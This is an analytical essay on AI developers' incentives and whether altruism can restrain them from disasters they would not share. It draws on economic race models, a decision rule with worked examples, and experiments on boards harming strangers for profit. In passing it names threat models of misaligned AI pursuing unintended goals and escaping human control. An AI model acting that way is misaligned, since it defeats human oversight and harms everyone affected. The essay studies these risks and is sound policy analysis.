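# Can Concern for Others Restrain AI Developers from Disasters That Would Spare Them?

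## Why shared fate matters and which disasters lack it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that several of their own leaders regard as dangerous. People who study the danger disagree about how much care to expect from these companies when no law compels it. One common reason for optimism is self-preservation. An AI that killed everyone would kill its builders too, so they have as much reason as anyone to prevent that. This reasoning depends on shared fate, meaning that those who cause a disaster would suffer it along with everyone else. Developers could escape many of the other harms that people fear from AI. They could live comfortably through mass unemployment or a war on another continent, and might make money from either. The question is whether concern for other people could restrain developers from causing such harms,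 as fear for themselves does when fate is shared.

### The argument from self-preservation

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, gave a version of the argument in August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He guessed, very roughly, that there was a 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further effort from those who already worried about it. His main reason was that AI would improve gradually, so systems would fail in small ways before they failed in fatal ones, and researchers would correct the cause. That holds only if researchers do correct the cause, rather than patch the symptom and release the system again. Shah expected the institutions building AI to be that careful because extinction would be just as bad for them as for everyone else.

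Set out in steps, the argument needs four premises:

1. The disaster would strike developers as hard as it strikes everybody else.
2. Developers recognise the danger while they can still avert it.
3. They would sooner give up the gains from going ahead than run the risk.
4. Holding back lowers the danger, whatever rivals do.

If all four are true, developers will take care even if they are thoroughly selfish.

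In the interview, Shah doubted that competition would push companies to build more powerful AI despite safety failures. He thought the usual comparison with nuclear weapons was misleading because a nuclear state threatens to hurt the other side, whereas anyone who releases a badly misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) is among the victims. He would worry somewhat if the United States and China each believed that whoever built the technology first would win everything, but even then he expected much less reckless behaviour, because extinction is worse than losing.

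Matthew Barnett made a stronger case in a May 2025 comment on *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, an essay against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of the mental work people do. He argued that developers cannot push extinction onto outsiders the way a factory dumps waste into a river, because they would die too and lose their billions of dollars in shares. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also spread widely. Each company therefore already weighs much of what society stands to gain or lose when it considers its own interests. In his view, companies that appear to be racing simply disagree about how likely disaster is and how much growth is worth.

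Self-interest of this kind can justify paying a great deal to remove a small risk of extinction, even for people who care only about themselves. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head.

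### Why people may race toward a disaster they would share

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, gives MIRI's explanation of why people are trying to build it anyway. MIRI thinks ordinary psychology explains more than the cynical view that an engineer who expects the world to end regardless may as well get rich first, though it grants that this view is partly right. Elon Musk gave a similar reason in 2025, when he said that AI was coming whether he built it or not, and that between watching and taking part, "I'd rather be a participant."

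Part of that psychology is habit. People in the field discuss high odds of catastrophe casually and have grown used to them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent and carried on developing it, while bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Founders tend to be optimistic about their own projects, too. MIRI suspects that many of those who speak of extinction accept the argument in the abstract but do not really expect that they and their families will die. Selection also plays a part, because people who took the danger fully to heart in 2015 did not start AI companies, so the field's leaders are those who had found a way to believe that things would work out.

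MIRI presents much of this as guesswork, informed by conversations with many of the founders before they started their companies. It also picks historical examples that fit its account. Thomas Midgley poisoned himself with the lead he insisted was safe, and the rocket pioneer Max Valier died when an experimental engine exploded, but there are no such stories about the many inventors who were careful. Still, MIRI's account rests only on the modest claim that intelligent people can misjudge a danger to themselves when the rewards are immediate and the harm is remote. Barnett, who is far less alarmed, also attributes the companies' behaviour to what they believe about the risk. If both are right about that, shared fate gives developers a motive to avoid disaster, but they may still fail to see it coming.

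Competition adds a separate difficulty, and economists' models disagree about it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. A single disaster would put both out of business for good. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance. Risk begins when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, and it can grow as the gap widens. The firms race when risk is low. When risk is high, racing is no longer stable, and a firm in the lead may pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At levels in between, either pattern can hold. Selfish firms can therefore restrain one another when the danger is great enough, though secrecy about progress makes this harder.

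Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion. His model begins with the race already under way and assumes by default that the rival will advance. A company that waits loses the prize if the rival's system works, and suffers the same catastrophe if it does not. Because the company faces the harm from a catastrophe whether it releases or waits, that harm cancels out of the decision, and a bigger catastrophe does not deter anyone. The two models reach different conclusions because they differ on whether a company can get its rival to hold back by holding back itself. Tan assumes it cannot, which resembles the replacement argument, the claim that restraint achieves nothing because someone else would do the same thing anyway.

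*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three labs racing from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it outdoes human scientists in every field. A catastrophe would destroy all three labs' stakes, but each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and speed also improves its chance of winning the market. In the main scenario, the racing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. This rule serves only the labs' joint interest, since the model leaves out losses to everyone else. In the model, then, self-preservation gives labs reason to be very cautious if they act together, but little reason if they act alone. The figures are illustrative, not forecasts.

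Some experimental evidence suggests that competition can lead people to take risks even when they would bear the harm themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward. An Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants often chose Unsafe even in the 90 percent group, with no significant difference from the 60 percent group. Exploratory analysis suggested that they were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so and when they were falling behind. A setback in a game is much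 less serious than death, so the result is better evidence of how people respond to rivals than of how they would treat a threat to their lives.

Company leaders have at least asked to be slowed down together. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for pacing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon voiced support. At the end of that month, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord does not address the pace of development.

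### Disasters that spare the developers

All of this concerns disasters that would affect the developers. Shah never claimed more than that, and AI Impacts noted in the transcript that he was considering only AI systems that pursue goals other than our own. In the discussion under *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, a reader asked him how likely he considered a terrible outcome without extinction, such as AI corrupting human values or stopping them from changing. Shah had acknowledged in the interview that people might slowly hand the economy over to AI and lose control of the future without any system deceiving them.

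Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it and are not paid for it. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist, gives the example of a bakery whose noise disturbs the neighbours. For an AI company, the equivalent of those neighbours is outsiders, meaning people harmed by its products or decisions who are not its owners, staff, customers or suppliers. Outsiders cannot put pressure on the company by ceasing to pay it, as an unhappy customer can.

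Several of the disasters that people fear from AI would fall mainly on outsiders:

- A company that sells software to replace call-centre workers and bookkeepers earns more with every post its customers cut.
- A model that sifts intercepted messages for a dictatorship's police puts dissidents in prison, while the people who trained it live under another government.
- Targeting software can pick the wrong house in a war thousands of miles from the office where engineers wrote it.
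- Criminals could use an AI system to shut down hospitals in a country with few security specialists, without touching the developer's own well-guarded network.
- A company whose AI far outstripped every rival's, and obeyed orders, could place its few leaders beyond the reach of voters, courts and competitors.

In the last of these cases, the developers gain exactly what others lose. As *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues, AI would give the people who could control it an unparalleled concentration of power. Work that keeps AI obedient therefore protects developers from the danger Shah had in mind, which they would share, but it also makes possible a disaster from which they might profit.

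Nobody has to intend the harm, either. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes companies, states and individuals giving AI a larger role because it benefits each of them in the short term, and notes that AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation to protect future profits. A developer in that position may never face a single decision that looks like it would cause a catastrophe.

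Exposure is a matter of degree. Mass unemployment would hurt AI companies to some extent, since people without wages buy less and may vote for punitive taxes, and an attack tool, once released, can be used against its maker. Exposure also varies within a company. A founder with voting control and a junior engineer whose job the next model could take have different stakes in how power and income are distributed.

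Even extinction is partly an externality, because most of the harm falls on other people. Anyone who weighs only their own share will therefore accept more risk than is best for society, as Katja Grace points out in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). She imagines someone deciding whether to release the largest model yet, who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it will doom humanity. This person may value humanity's future highly and still decide that improving its chances by 1 percent isn't worth the heavy damage that cancelling the project would do to their career.

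The figures from Jones show how wide the gap can be. At $100,000 a head, the 5,000 employees of an imaginary AI company would together value avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $500 million. For the roughly 340 million people of the United States, the total would be $34 trillion. A company that expected to earn $1 billion by running the risk could find it worthwhile if it counted only its employees, but the loss to the whole country would make it indefensible. Barnett is right that developers could not escape extinction, but they might still weigh only their own small share of the loss. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh makes the general point that private actors buy too little safety because extra safety is worth more to society than to whoever pays for it. If a disaster would spare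 developers altogether, they would have no share of the loss to weigh.

### What could take the place of self-preservation

Law and liability could substitute for shared fate. A law can forbid a product outright, and liability makes a company pay for part of the harm it does to outsiders. Tan finds that a large enough liability would remove the incentive to release AI too early. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, that liability can be a useful tool but does not resolve his larger concerns. He also said that sector-by-sector rules fit badly when the same system can help with both drug discovery and hacking. Law and liability affect concern for others only in some cases, such as when a statute protects an employee who reports a danger.

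The remaining candidates are other-regarding motives, which are reasons to act that depend on what happens to other people or what they think, beyond one's own safety and income. The plainest is altruism, where a developer holds back because strangers would suffer. A sense of mission ties people to a purpose their company professes, such as benefiting humanity. Professional ethics are the standards that engineers and scientists hold each other to. Concern for family extends a person's interest to children who will live in whatever world AI produces. Concern for reputation makes the opinions of friends, colleagues and the public matter. This last motive is partly selfish, but it restrains a developer only if other people disapprove.

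Concern for others could, in theory, encourage restraint. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own lost profits, but the two economists remark that if firms also took losses to society into account, restraint would be easier to sustain and racing would prevail in fewer circumstances. People may not care much about distant strangers, however. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* describes asking students to imagine cutting off a fingertip while watching news of an earthquake that has killed over 100,000 people abroad. The students admit that they would talk about the finger when they phoned their mothers.

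A motive can substitute for self-preservation only if it changes a decision, in time, by enough, and at the companies that matter. Suppose an AI company is about to sell a surveillance system to a government that jails its critics. If engineers feel uneasy but finish the work anyway, their unease has changed no decision. If the company cancels the contract a year later, after the police have made their arrests, it has acted too late. If it removes one feature but the police can still find the same people, the change is too small. And if it refuses the contract but an equally capable company takes it the following week, the refusal does little for the critics.

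## How much concern for others restraint requires

How much a developer must care about strangers before it holds back depends on what it would give up by doing so and how much harm it would prevent. A simple decision rule illustrates how these quantities relate, although AI companies don't make these decisions by formula and most of the terms are hard to measure.

### A rule for holding back

Suppose a company must decide whether to release a system that might cause a disaster. Under the rule, it holds back if:

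Δp·s·L + a·(Δp·H − B) + r ≥ G

- Δp is the fall in the chance of disaster that this company's restraint would bring about.
- L is what the company would lose in a disaster that hit it fully, and s is its actual exposure, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).
- H is the harm the disaster would do to strangers.
- B is the benefit that strangers would miss if the company held back, such as a medicine that arrives later.
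- a is the weight that the company's decision-makers put on strangers. At 1, a stranger's dollar matters as much to them as their own. At 0, it does not matter at all.
- r is the value of the good name and family ties that they would keep by holding back.
- G is the private gain from going ahead.

The first term, which represents self-preservation, disappears when a disaster would spare the company, because s is then close to zero. Concern for strangers and the value of reputation and family then have to outweigh G by themselves. If r and B are also zero, the company holds back only if a is at least G/(Δp·H).

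A company might expect to earn $1 billion from software that does office work. In the bad outcome, 10 million people would lose $20,000 each, or $200 billion in total. If holding back would lower the chance of that outcome by ten percentage points, it would avert $20 billion of harm on average. The company's leaders would then forgo the $1 billion if they gave other people's losses a weight of only 0.05, which means they would give up a dollar to spare strangers a loss of twenty.

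The requirement is much harder to meet in two cases. If rivals would release similar software anyway nine times in ten, this company's restraint lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, and the required weight rises to 0.5. People may also fail to grasp the size of the harm. If the leaders' concern reflects only a tenth of it, every required weight rises tenfold.

| Who holds back, and by how much this lowers the chance of disaster | Weight needed if they feel the full harm | Weight needed if they feel a tenth of it |
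|---|---|---|
| Company giving up $1 billion, 10 percentage points | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| The same company when rivals would act anyway nine times in ten, 1 percentage point | 0.5 | 5 |
| Employee giving up $500,000, 1 in 100,000 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

A weight of 5 would mean that developers value each dollar of harm to others that they do recognize as much as five dollars of their own. That is a great deal to ask, though it is less absurd than it sounds, because $20,000 matters far more to a laid-off clerk than to a wealthy founder.

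The employee in the last row has almost no influence over the outcome, yet needs less concern for strangers than the company with eager rivals, because the employee's sacrifice is also small. A one-in-100,000 chance of preventing $200 billion of harm prevents $2 million of harm on average. People may reasonably hesitate to act on a calculation like this. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals 8,000 deaths on average. He takes that figure seriously but does not base a moral prohibition on it alone, because decision theorists still dispute whether tiny probabilities and enormous harms should simply be multiplied.

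G can also be much smaller than in the example, especially when a developer is choosing whether to release now or later. In November 2026, Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news. If investors reward a short delay, even weak concern for strangers could be enough to cause one. But a brief rise in the share price is weak evidence about what it would cost to cancel a profitable product.

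### Why ten million victims may not feel much worse than ten thousand

The assumption that people feel a tenth of the harm may be too generous. Psychologists call the tendency to pay little attention to how many people something affects scope neglect. *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) tested for a similar insensitivity in senior officials from 22 United States government agencies, who handle this kind of evidence at work. Each official read about six hypothetical programmes and stated the highest cost at which they would support funding each one from their department's budget. The researchers randomly varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it changed the outcome that mattered or only a step on the way, then combined these features into a single measure of impact.

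If the officials had valued programmes in proportion to their impact, a programme with twice the impact would have been worth twice as much to them, which economists call an elasticity of 1. The officials' elasticity was 0.33, and that of 500 members of the American public was 0.21. At those elasticities, a programme with a thousand times the impact would be worth only about ten times as much to the officials and about four times as much to the members of the public.

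Suppose a company's leaders correctly judge a harm to 10,000 people, and respond to bigger harms as the officials responded to bigger programmes. The same harm to 10 million people would then feel about ten times worse to them instead of a thousand times worse. Because they would feel only about a hundredth of the harm, the weight required in the easiest case would rise from 0.05 to about 5. This extrapolates far beyond the original result, since Toma and Bell studied public benefits, not harms done for profit, and the elasticity may not stay the same over so wide a range.

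Part of the insensitivity may reflect the officials' own preferences, since an official whose career benefits from launching a programme may not care much about its exact size. But simple aids made the officials more sensitive to scale. Showing two similar programmes side by side raised their elasticity by 0.26. A calculator that converted total cost into yearly cost per person raised it by 0.20, although it used only numbers already on the screen. If the officials had just been indifferent to scale, rearranging the same facts should not have changed their answers. Toma and Bell conclude that much of the problem is the difficulty of turning a large number into a value. They suggest that people start from a default figure and adjust it too little in response to the evidence, which can lead them to overvalue small programmes and undervalue large ones.

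An AI company could use similar aids, such as comparing the expected job losses from two versions of a product side by side or calculating the harm to outsiders per dollar of revenue. But even the side-by-side comparison left the officials at roughly 0.6, and they had a researcher to supply the figures. At a company, someone would first have to ask for an estimate of the harm, and people who stand to profit from a product may prefer not to.

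### When someone else would do it anyway

If the replacement argument is entirely true, Δp is zero and even a very caring developer has no reason to hold back. For this to hold, a rival must be able and willing to do the same thing just as soon, with consequences just as bad, and its decision must not depend on what the first developer does. A company that refuses to sell a common product offered by a dozen others is roughly in this position, but if a company with a year's lead refused, everyone else would have a year to prepare.

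People often treat a rival's probable action as certain. In the example, a 90 percent chance of replacement makes restraint ten times harder to justify, but a company whose leaders valued a stranger's dollar at 60 cents would still hold back. The argument that a rival would go ahead anyway becomes an excuse when the developer would go ahead even if its rivals stopped. The next section covers experiments on how readily people use this excuse.

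Häggström counts "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among several likely reasons why company leaders who speak openly of extinction keep building AI. As an example, he cites Sam Altman's remark in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". He insists that explaining this behaviour does not excuse it. In his view, combining the argument with commercial incentives amounts to always betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate.

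How much concern for strangers a developer needs in order to hold back depends on what it expects other developers to do. Suppose three companies could release the office software. If two are going ahead, the third can lower the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, so it must give strangers a weight of 0.5 to hold back. If the other two are holding back, nobody would replace the third, so its restraint lowers the chance by the full ten points and a weight of 0.05 is enough. Even if having the market to itself tripled its gain, it would need a weight of only 0.15. Companies with a weight of 0.2 would therefore all hold back if they expected the others to, and all go ahead if they did not.

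The replacement argument becomes true when every company relies on it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes this point about an imaginary company that mistreats digital copies of human minds because it fears that competitors will get ahead. If every company reasoned this way, they would create the competition they feared, whereas much of the reason for competing would disappear if they all rejected this reasoning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies similar logic to countries, arguing that the United States has no urgent need to race if China, for example, is not planning to build AGI rapidly.

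AI developers have recognised the problem for years. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, warned that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety. They treated this as a collective action problem, in which each party's incentives lead to a result that is worse for all of them, and looked for ways to make cooperation easier.

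Anthropic has since cited the same problem to explain why it will not always hold back alone. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, as Semafor reported. One executive told *Time* that it did not make sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

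This goes further than the ordinary replacement argument, because it implies that restraint could make the world more dangerous. It is also a forecast, since Anthropic wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. The policy does commit Anthropic to following stricter industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A developer that sincerely believed the replacement argument and wanted to escape the situation it describes would behave this way. The difficulty is that if each company waits for proof that the others are holding back before it does so itself, none of them will start.

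A law that applied to everyone would remove that difficulty, and Amodei called for laws to slow the most advanced development when he announced the November delay. Asking for such a law does not prove concern for others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In an account of the work by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may want common rules simply to relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. That explanation works best for a disaster that would hurt the firms too. A purely selfish firm would have much less reason to want a rule against a disaster it could profit from without suffering, unless the rule also protected its lead. Support for limits on surveillance sales or job-replacing software would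 therefore be stronger evidence of altruism than support for limits on AI that might kill everyone.

### When concern for others favours going ahead

So far the example has left out B, the benefit that strangers would lose if the developer held back. Suppose the office software would also make services cheaper and speed up medical research, benefits worth $30 billion to the public. Holding back would avert $20 billion of expected harm but forgo these benefits, leaving strangers as a group $10 billion worse off. The more a developer cared about them, the more reason it would have to release the software. Altruism encourages restraint only when Δp·H is larger than B.

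AI companies often give reasons of this kind. Anthropic introduces its safety policy by saying that AI could speed up scientific discovery, revolutionise healthcare and improve education. The policy aims to ensure that the benefits of the company's models exceed their harms for the world as a whole, and the company's public risk reports are meant to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. A sincere altruist could use that test, but so could a company looking for a respectable reason to do what it already wanted to do, because the company makes the first estimate of both the benefits and the risks.

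Some people would accept a high risk for such benefits. In 2023 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction a person would accept to continue AI development. He put his own at 2 percent. As Häggström recounts, Aaronson reasoned that many other things threaten humanity and that AI might save us from them. His reason is benevolent, so greater concern for humanity would not necessarily change his mind.

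Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2 percent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be slightly below one half. Developers could make the same mistake with disasters that would spare them. A company might find that each new product does more good than harm on its own, even though the products together put more people out of work than the economy can absorb.

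Developers can also count benefits and harms inconsistently. If rivals would release the same software nine times in ten, nine-tenths of both the expected benefit and the expected harm would occur anyway. Restraint would then reduce the expected benefit by only $3 billion and the expected harm by $2 billion. A company that discounts the harm because rivals would cause it anyway cannot also count the whole benefit, unless it can explain why only its own version would produce cures.

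Companies usually explain their decision to build AI by saying that their version would be better or safer. Altman used this reasoning in May 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Häggström traces a series of companies to the same idea. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI began with a similar ideal and a distrust of DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and Musk's xAI.

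"Better us than them" can be correct, but a safer company reduces the danger only if it displaces a more dangerous one or makes it behave better. Suppose one company's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if released, and a rival's has a 15 percent chance. If the first company holds back, the rival has a 90 percent chance of releasing its system, so the overall chance of disaster is 13.5 percent. If releasing the safer system keeps the rival out of the market, the chance falls to 10 percent, and concern for others favors releasing it. But if the rival is just as likely to release its system either way, and each system could cause the disaster independently, the chance rises to about 22 percent.

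The history that Häggström describes offers little sign of displacement. OpenAI did not drive DeepMind out of the field, and Anthropic did not drive out OpenAI. Each new company may still have improved its rivals' habits, or won influence over regulation that it could not have had from outside. Critics doubt that this is enough. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) objects that Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". Anthropic could reply that it races because it believes the warning, so the disagreement is hard to settle by asking who cares more.

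Adding up benefits and harms also hides that they may fall on different people. A patient who gets a new drug and a bookkeeper who loses a job are both strangers to the developer, but the drug does not compensate the bookkeeper. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* objects to such lesser-evil reasoning because people rightly set a very high bar for harming some individuals to possibly benefit others. Häggström argues that a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge should at least ask for the passengers' consent, whereas AI companies have asked almost nobody. He accepts that individual consent cannot work here, because giving everyone a veto would block any large project, and argues for democratic approval instead. A developer that took these objections seriously might hold back even when its own sums favoured going ahead.

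### When the least concerned company sets the level of safety

All these calculations treat the rivals' behaviour as given. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models the rivals' choices together. In the model, two or more developers each decide how tightly to restrict their own technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize, and those with more powerful technology are more likely to win it.

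Each developer i tries to make the following sum as large as possible:

(1 − F) · wᵢ · πᵢ − F

Here F is the chance of catastrophe and wᵢ is the developer's chance of winning if there is none. Every developer loses 1 in a catastrophe, so πᵢ measures how much this developer values the prize compared with avoiding catastrophe. Someone who would accept no added risk to win has a π of zero. Polborn finds that position in the memoir of Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk igniting the atmosphere. Compton later agreed to proceed if the chance of igniting it was below about three in a million.

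Having tighter restrictions than a rival makes a developer less likely to win without making anyone safer, because the rival's looser restrictions already determine the chance of catastrophe. The developer therefore loosens its restrictions to match the rival's. Once all developers have the same restrictions, the one with the highest π has the strongest reason to loosen them further, and the others follow if it does. The most reckless developer's preferences alone therefore determine how much risk everyone takes.

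Polborn gives an example in which risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, and every developer considers catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. If a technical advantage helps moderately in the contest, two developers end up with about a 7 percent chance of catastrophe. If even a slight advantage is nearly decisive, the chance is about 42 percent. With ten developers, the two figures fall to about 3 and 21 percent, because a small advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. These are the safest stable outcomes in the model. It is also always stable for every developer to abandon all restrictions, since a developer gains nothing by being the only careful one.

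These results assume that a catastrophe hurts every developer equally. Polborn suggests that the catastrophe could also represent AI rapidly replacing most jobs, but only if this would be bad for the developers too. Modeling a disaster that spared them would require two changes. The winner would keep the prize even after a disaster, and the harm to strangers, multiplied by a, would replace the developer's own loss. The developer with the highest π would then be the one that cared least about strangers relative to what it stood to gain.

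Suppose two companies in the office software example compete for a $1 billion prize, the possible harm is again $200 billion, and a technical advantage helps moderately. If both have a weight of 0.05, the adapted model gives a 7.5 percent chance of disaster. If one company's weight is only 0.005, the chance rises to 75 percent, whatever the other company's weight. If one company does not care about strangers at all, nothing in the model restrains it. The more caring company can refuse to join in, but it would lose the contest without protecting anyone.

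That conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Developers in Polborn's model choose at the same time, know what the others want and cannot bind themselves in advance. Their restrictions have no drawback except a weaker position in the contest. Most importantly, the danger depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions. That last assumption fits a single fatal accident better than unemployment or repression, where each additional product or contract can harm more people, so one company's refusal can still spare some of them.

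In the later model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, having more firms makes the race riskier, reversing an earlier finding, because each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. When there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good, since a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them anyway. A cautious firm also has more influence in the newer model. If it can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down in response. Its restraint could then lower the chance of disaster by more than its own contribution to that risk, the opposite of what the replacement argument assumes.

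## What experiments show about harming strangers for gain

The decision rule does not specify how much weight people give to strangers when money is at stake. Nobody has measured this in the leaders of an AI company, but psychologists and economists have often put students, managers and occasionally company directors in situations where they could profit by harming someone else. The results vary widely with the setting, and people who would protect a stranger in one role may sacrifice one in another.

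### The boards that kept a dangerous drug on sale

Armstrong (1977), in *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, had groups of seven play the board of the drug company Upjohn, which in 1969 faced a government ban on its antibiotic Panalba. According to their briefing, the drug caused 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year. Competitors sold substitutes that worked equally well, cost about the same and did not have the serious side effects. Panalba brought in $18 million a year, or 12 percent of the company's American income. Each board had 45 minutes to choose among five options, ranging from recalling the drug at once to fighting the ban with lawyers and political pressure.

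None of the 57 boards in the basic version recalled the drug, and 79 percent chose to fight the ban. Armstrong also described the case to 71 managers, students and academics who played no role in it. Ninety-seven percent of them called fighting the ban irresponsible, and only 2 percent said they would have fought it as chairman.

Armstrong did not tell the basic boards to maximise profit. When he gave that instruction to 41 other boards, the results were almost the same, so participants seem to have already assumed that a board's job is to protect shareholders. Yet of the 268 participants he asked before the exercise, only 21 percent said that as managers they would put shareholders first, while 76 percent said they would serve everyone with a stake in the company. Afterwards, they rated their own conduct as closer to the shareholder view than they had predicted. People's sincere statements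 about how they would run a company may therefore be a poor guide to their behaviour.

Armstrong then told some boards that they answered to customers, employees and other groups as well as shareholders, and gave representatives of those groups seats on other boards. Both kinds of board also saw estimates of what each option would cost shareholders, customers and employees.

| Version of the board | Number of boards | Fought the ban | Chose something in between | Recalled the drug |
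|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated duty | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Duty to shareholders | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Duty to all groups | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Seats for other groups | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

Across the last two versions, 22 percent of 116 boards fought the ban on the drug Panalba. Most boards still did not recall it, and the options between recalling the drug and fighting the ban included selling it as hard as possible until the ban took effect.

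Neither change worked alone. Among boards with no stated duty, the 24 that saw the losses to customers and employees behaved no better than the 30 that saw only the losses to shareholders. An AI company that commissions a study of how many jobs its product will destroy may get little from it if its directors don't consider those jobs their responsibility. The broader duty also had a limit that matters for AI. Armstrong's instructions covered groups that contribute to the company, including the local community, but told boards not to try to serve society in general. That duty covered Panalba's victims, who were customers, but it would not have covered a bookkeeper in another country who lost her job to an AI company's software.

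By Armstrong's estimates, a recall would cost shareholders $20 million and employees $2 million. Fighting the ban would cost shareholders only $4 million, but customers would lose $33.8 million and employees $0.2 million. Under the decision rule, a board should prefer the recall if it values a dollar lost by others at least half as much as a dollar lost by shareholders. That is ten times the weight that the office software company needed in its easiest case, so a board could fail the Panalba test and still care enough about others to pass an easier one.

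Most participants were students, and the exercise was slanted in some ways. Three of the seven directors in the basic version began with a favourable view of Panalba, and the president's instructions described a friendly judge who could delay the ban but included no comparable plan for a recall. Armstrong also invented the loss figures to make the case extreme. But boards run by 32 other people chose much as his own did, and 90 percent of the 32 participants he surveyed could not guess that he was studying irresponsibility.

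Upjohn defended the real drug in a reply reproduced in *The Case of the Detrimental Drug* (Armstrong, 1980). The company pointed out that some thirty countries allowed the drug and said it would go to court again "because FDA [the Food and Drug Administration] was wrong". If its directors believed that, they were disputing the evidence and may have cared about patients as much as anyone. The role-players could less easily dispute the harm, but some misread their briefing in ways that minimised it. Others said they were just following their role. Both responses are forms of moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's name for the ways people switch off their own moral standards.

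### Directors deciding with shareholders' money and with their own

Students might behave as they imagine hard-nosed directors do. Rose (2007), in *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility*, avoided this problem by recruiting 34 serving directors of very large American companies at a training seminar, who had sat on six boards on average. He randomly assigned half to decide as directors of a listed company and half as partners in a private firm, which does not owe outside shareholders the same legal duties.

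In one case, the firm could legally cut down one of the last stands of old-growth forest in Oregon. In the other, its plastics factory released two toxins that were equally dangerous to human health, but the law limited only one of them. Participants voted on whether to pay for equipment to control the unregulated one. Both descriptions stated that profits would suffer even after allowing for good or bad publicity, so concern for reputation was not a selfish reason to hold back.

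Only 2 of the 17 people acting as directors voted to control the unregulated toxin, compared with 14 of the 17 acting as partners. One director and 7 partners voted to preserve the forest. When Rose interviewed them afterwards, everyone recognised the ethical problem, and most of the directors said that it upset them. They nearly always explained their votes by their legal duty. One said, "I cannot violate my responsibility to owners." A lawyer in the group said that recent rules requiring directors to be independent had made him more careful to keep his personal wishes out of his decisions.

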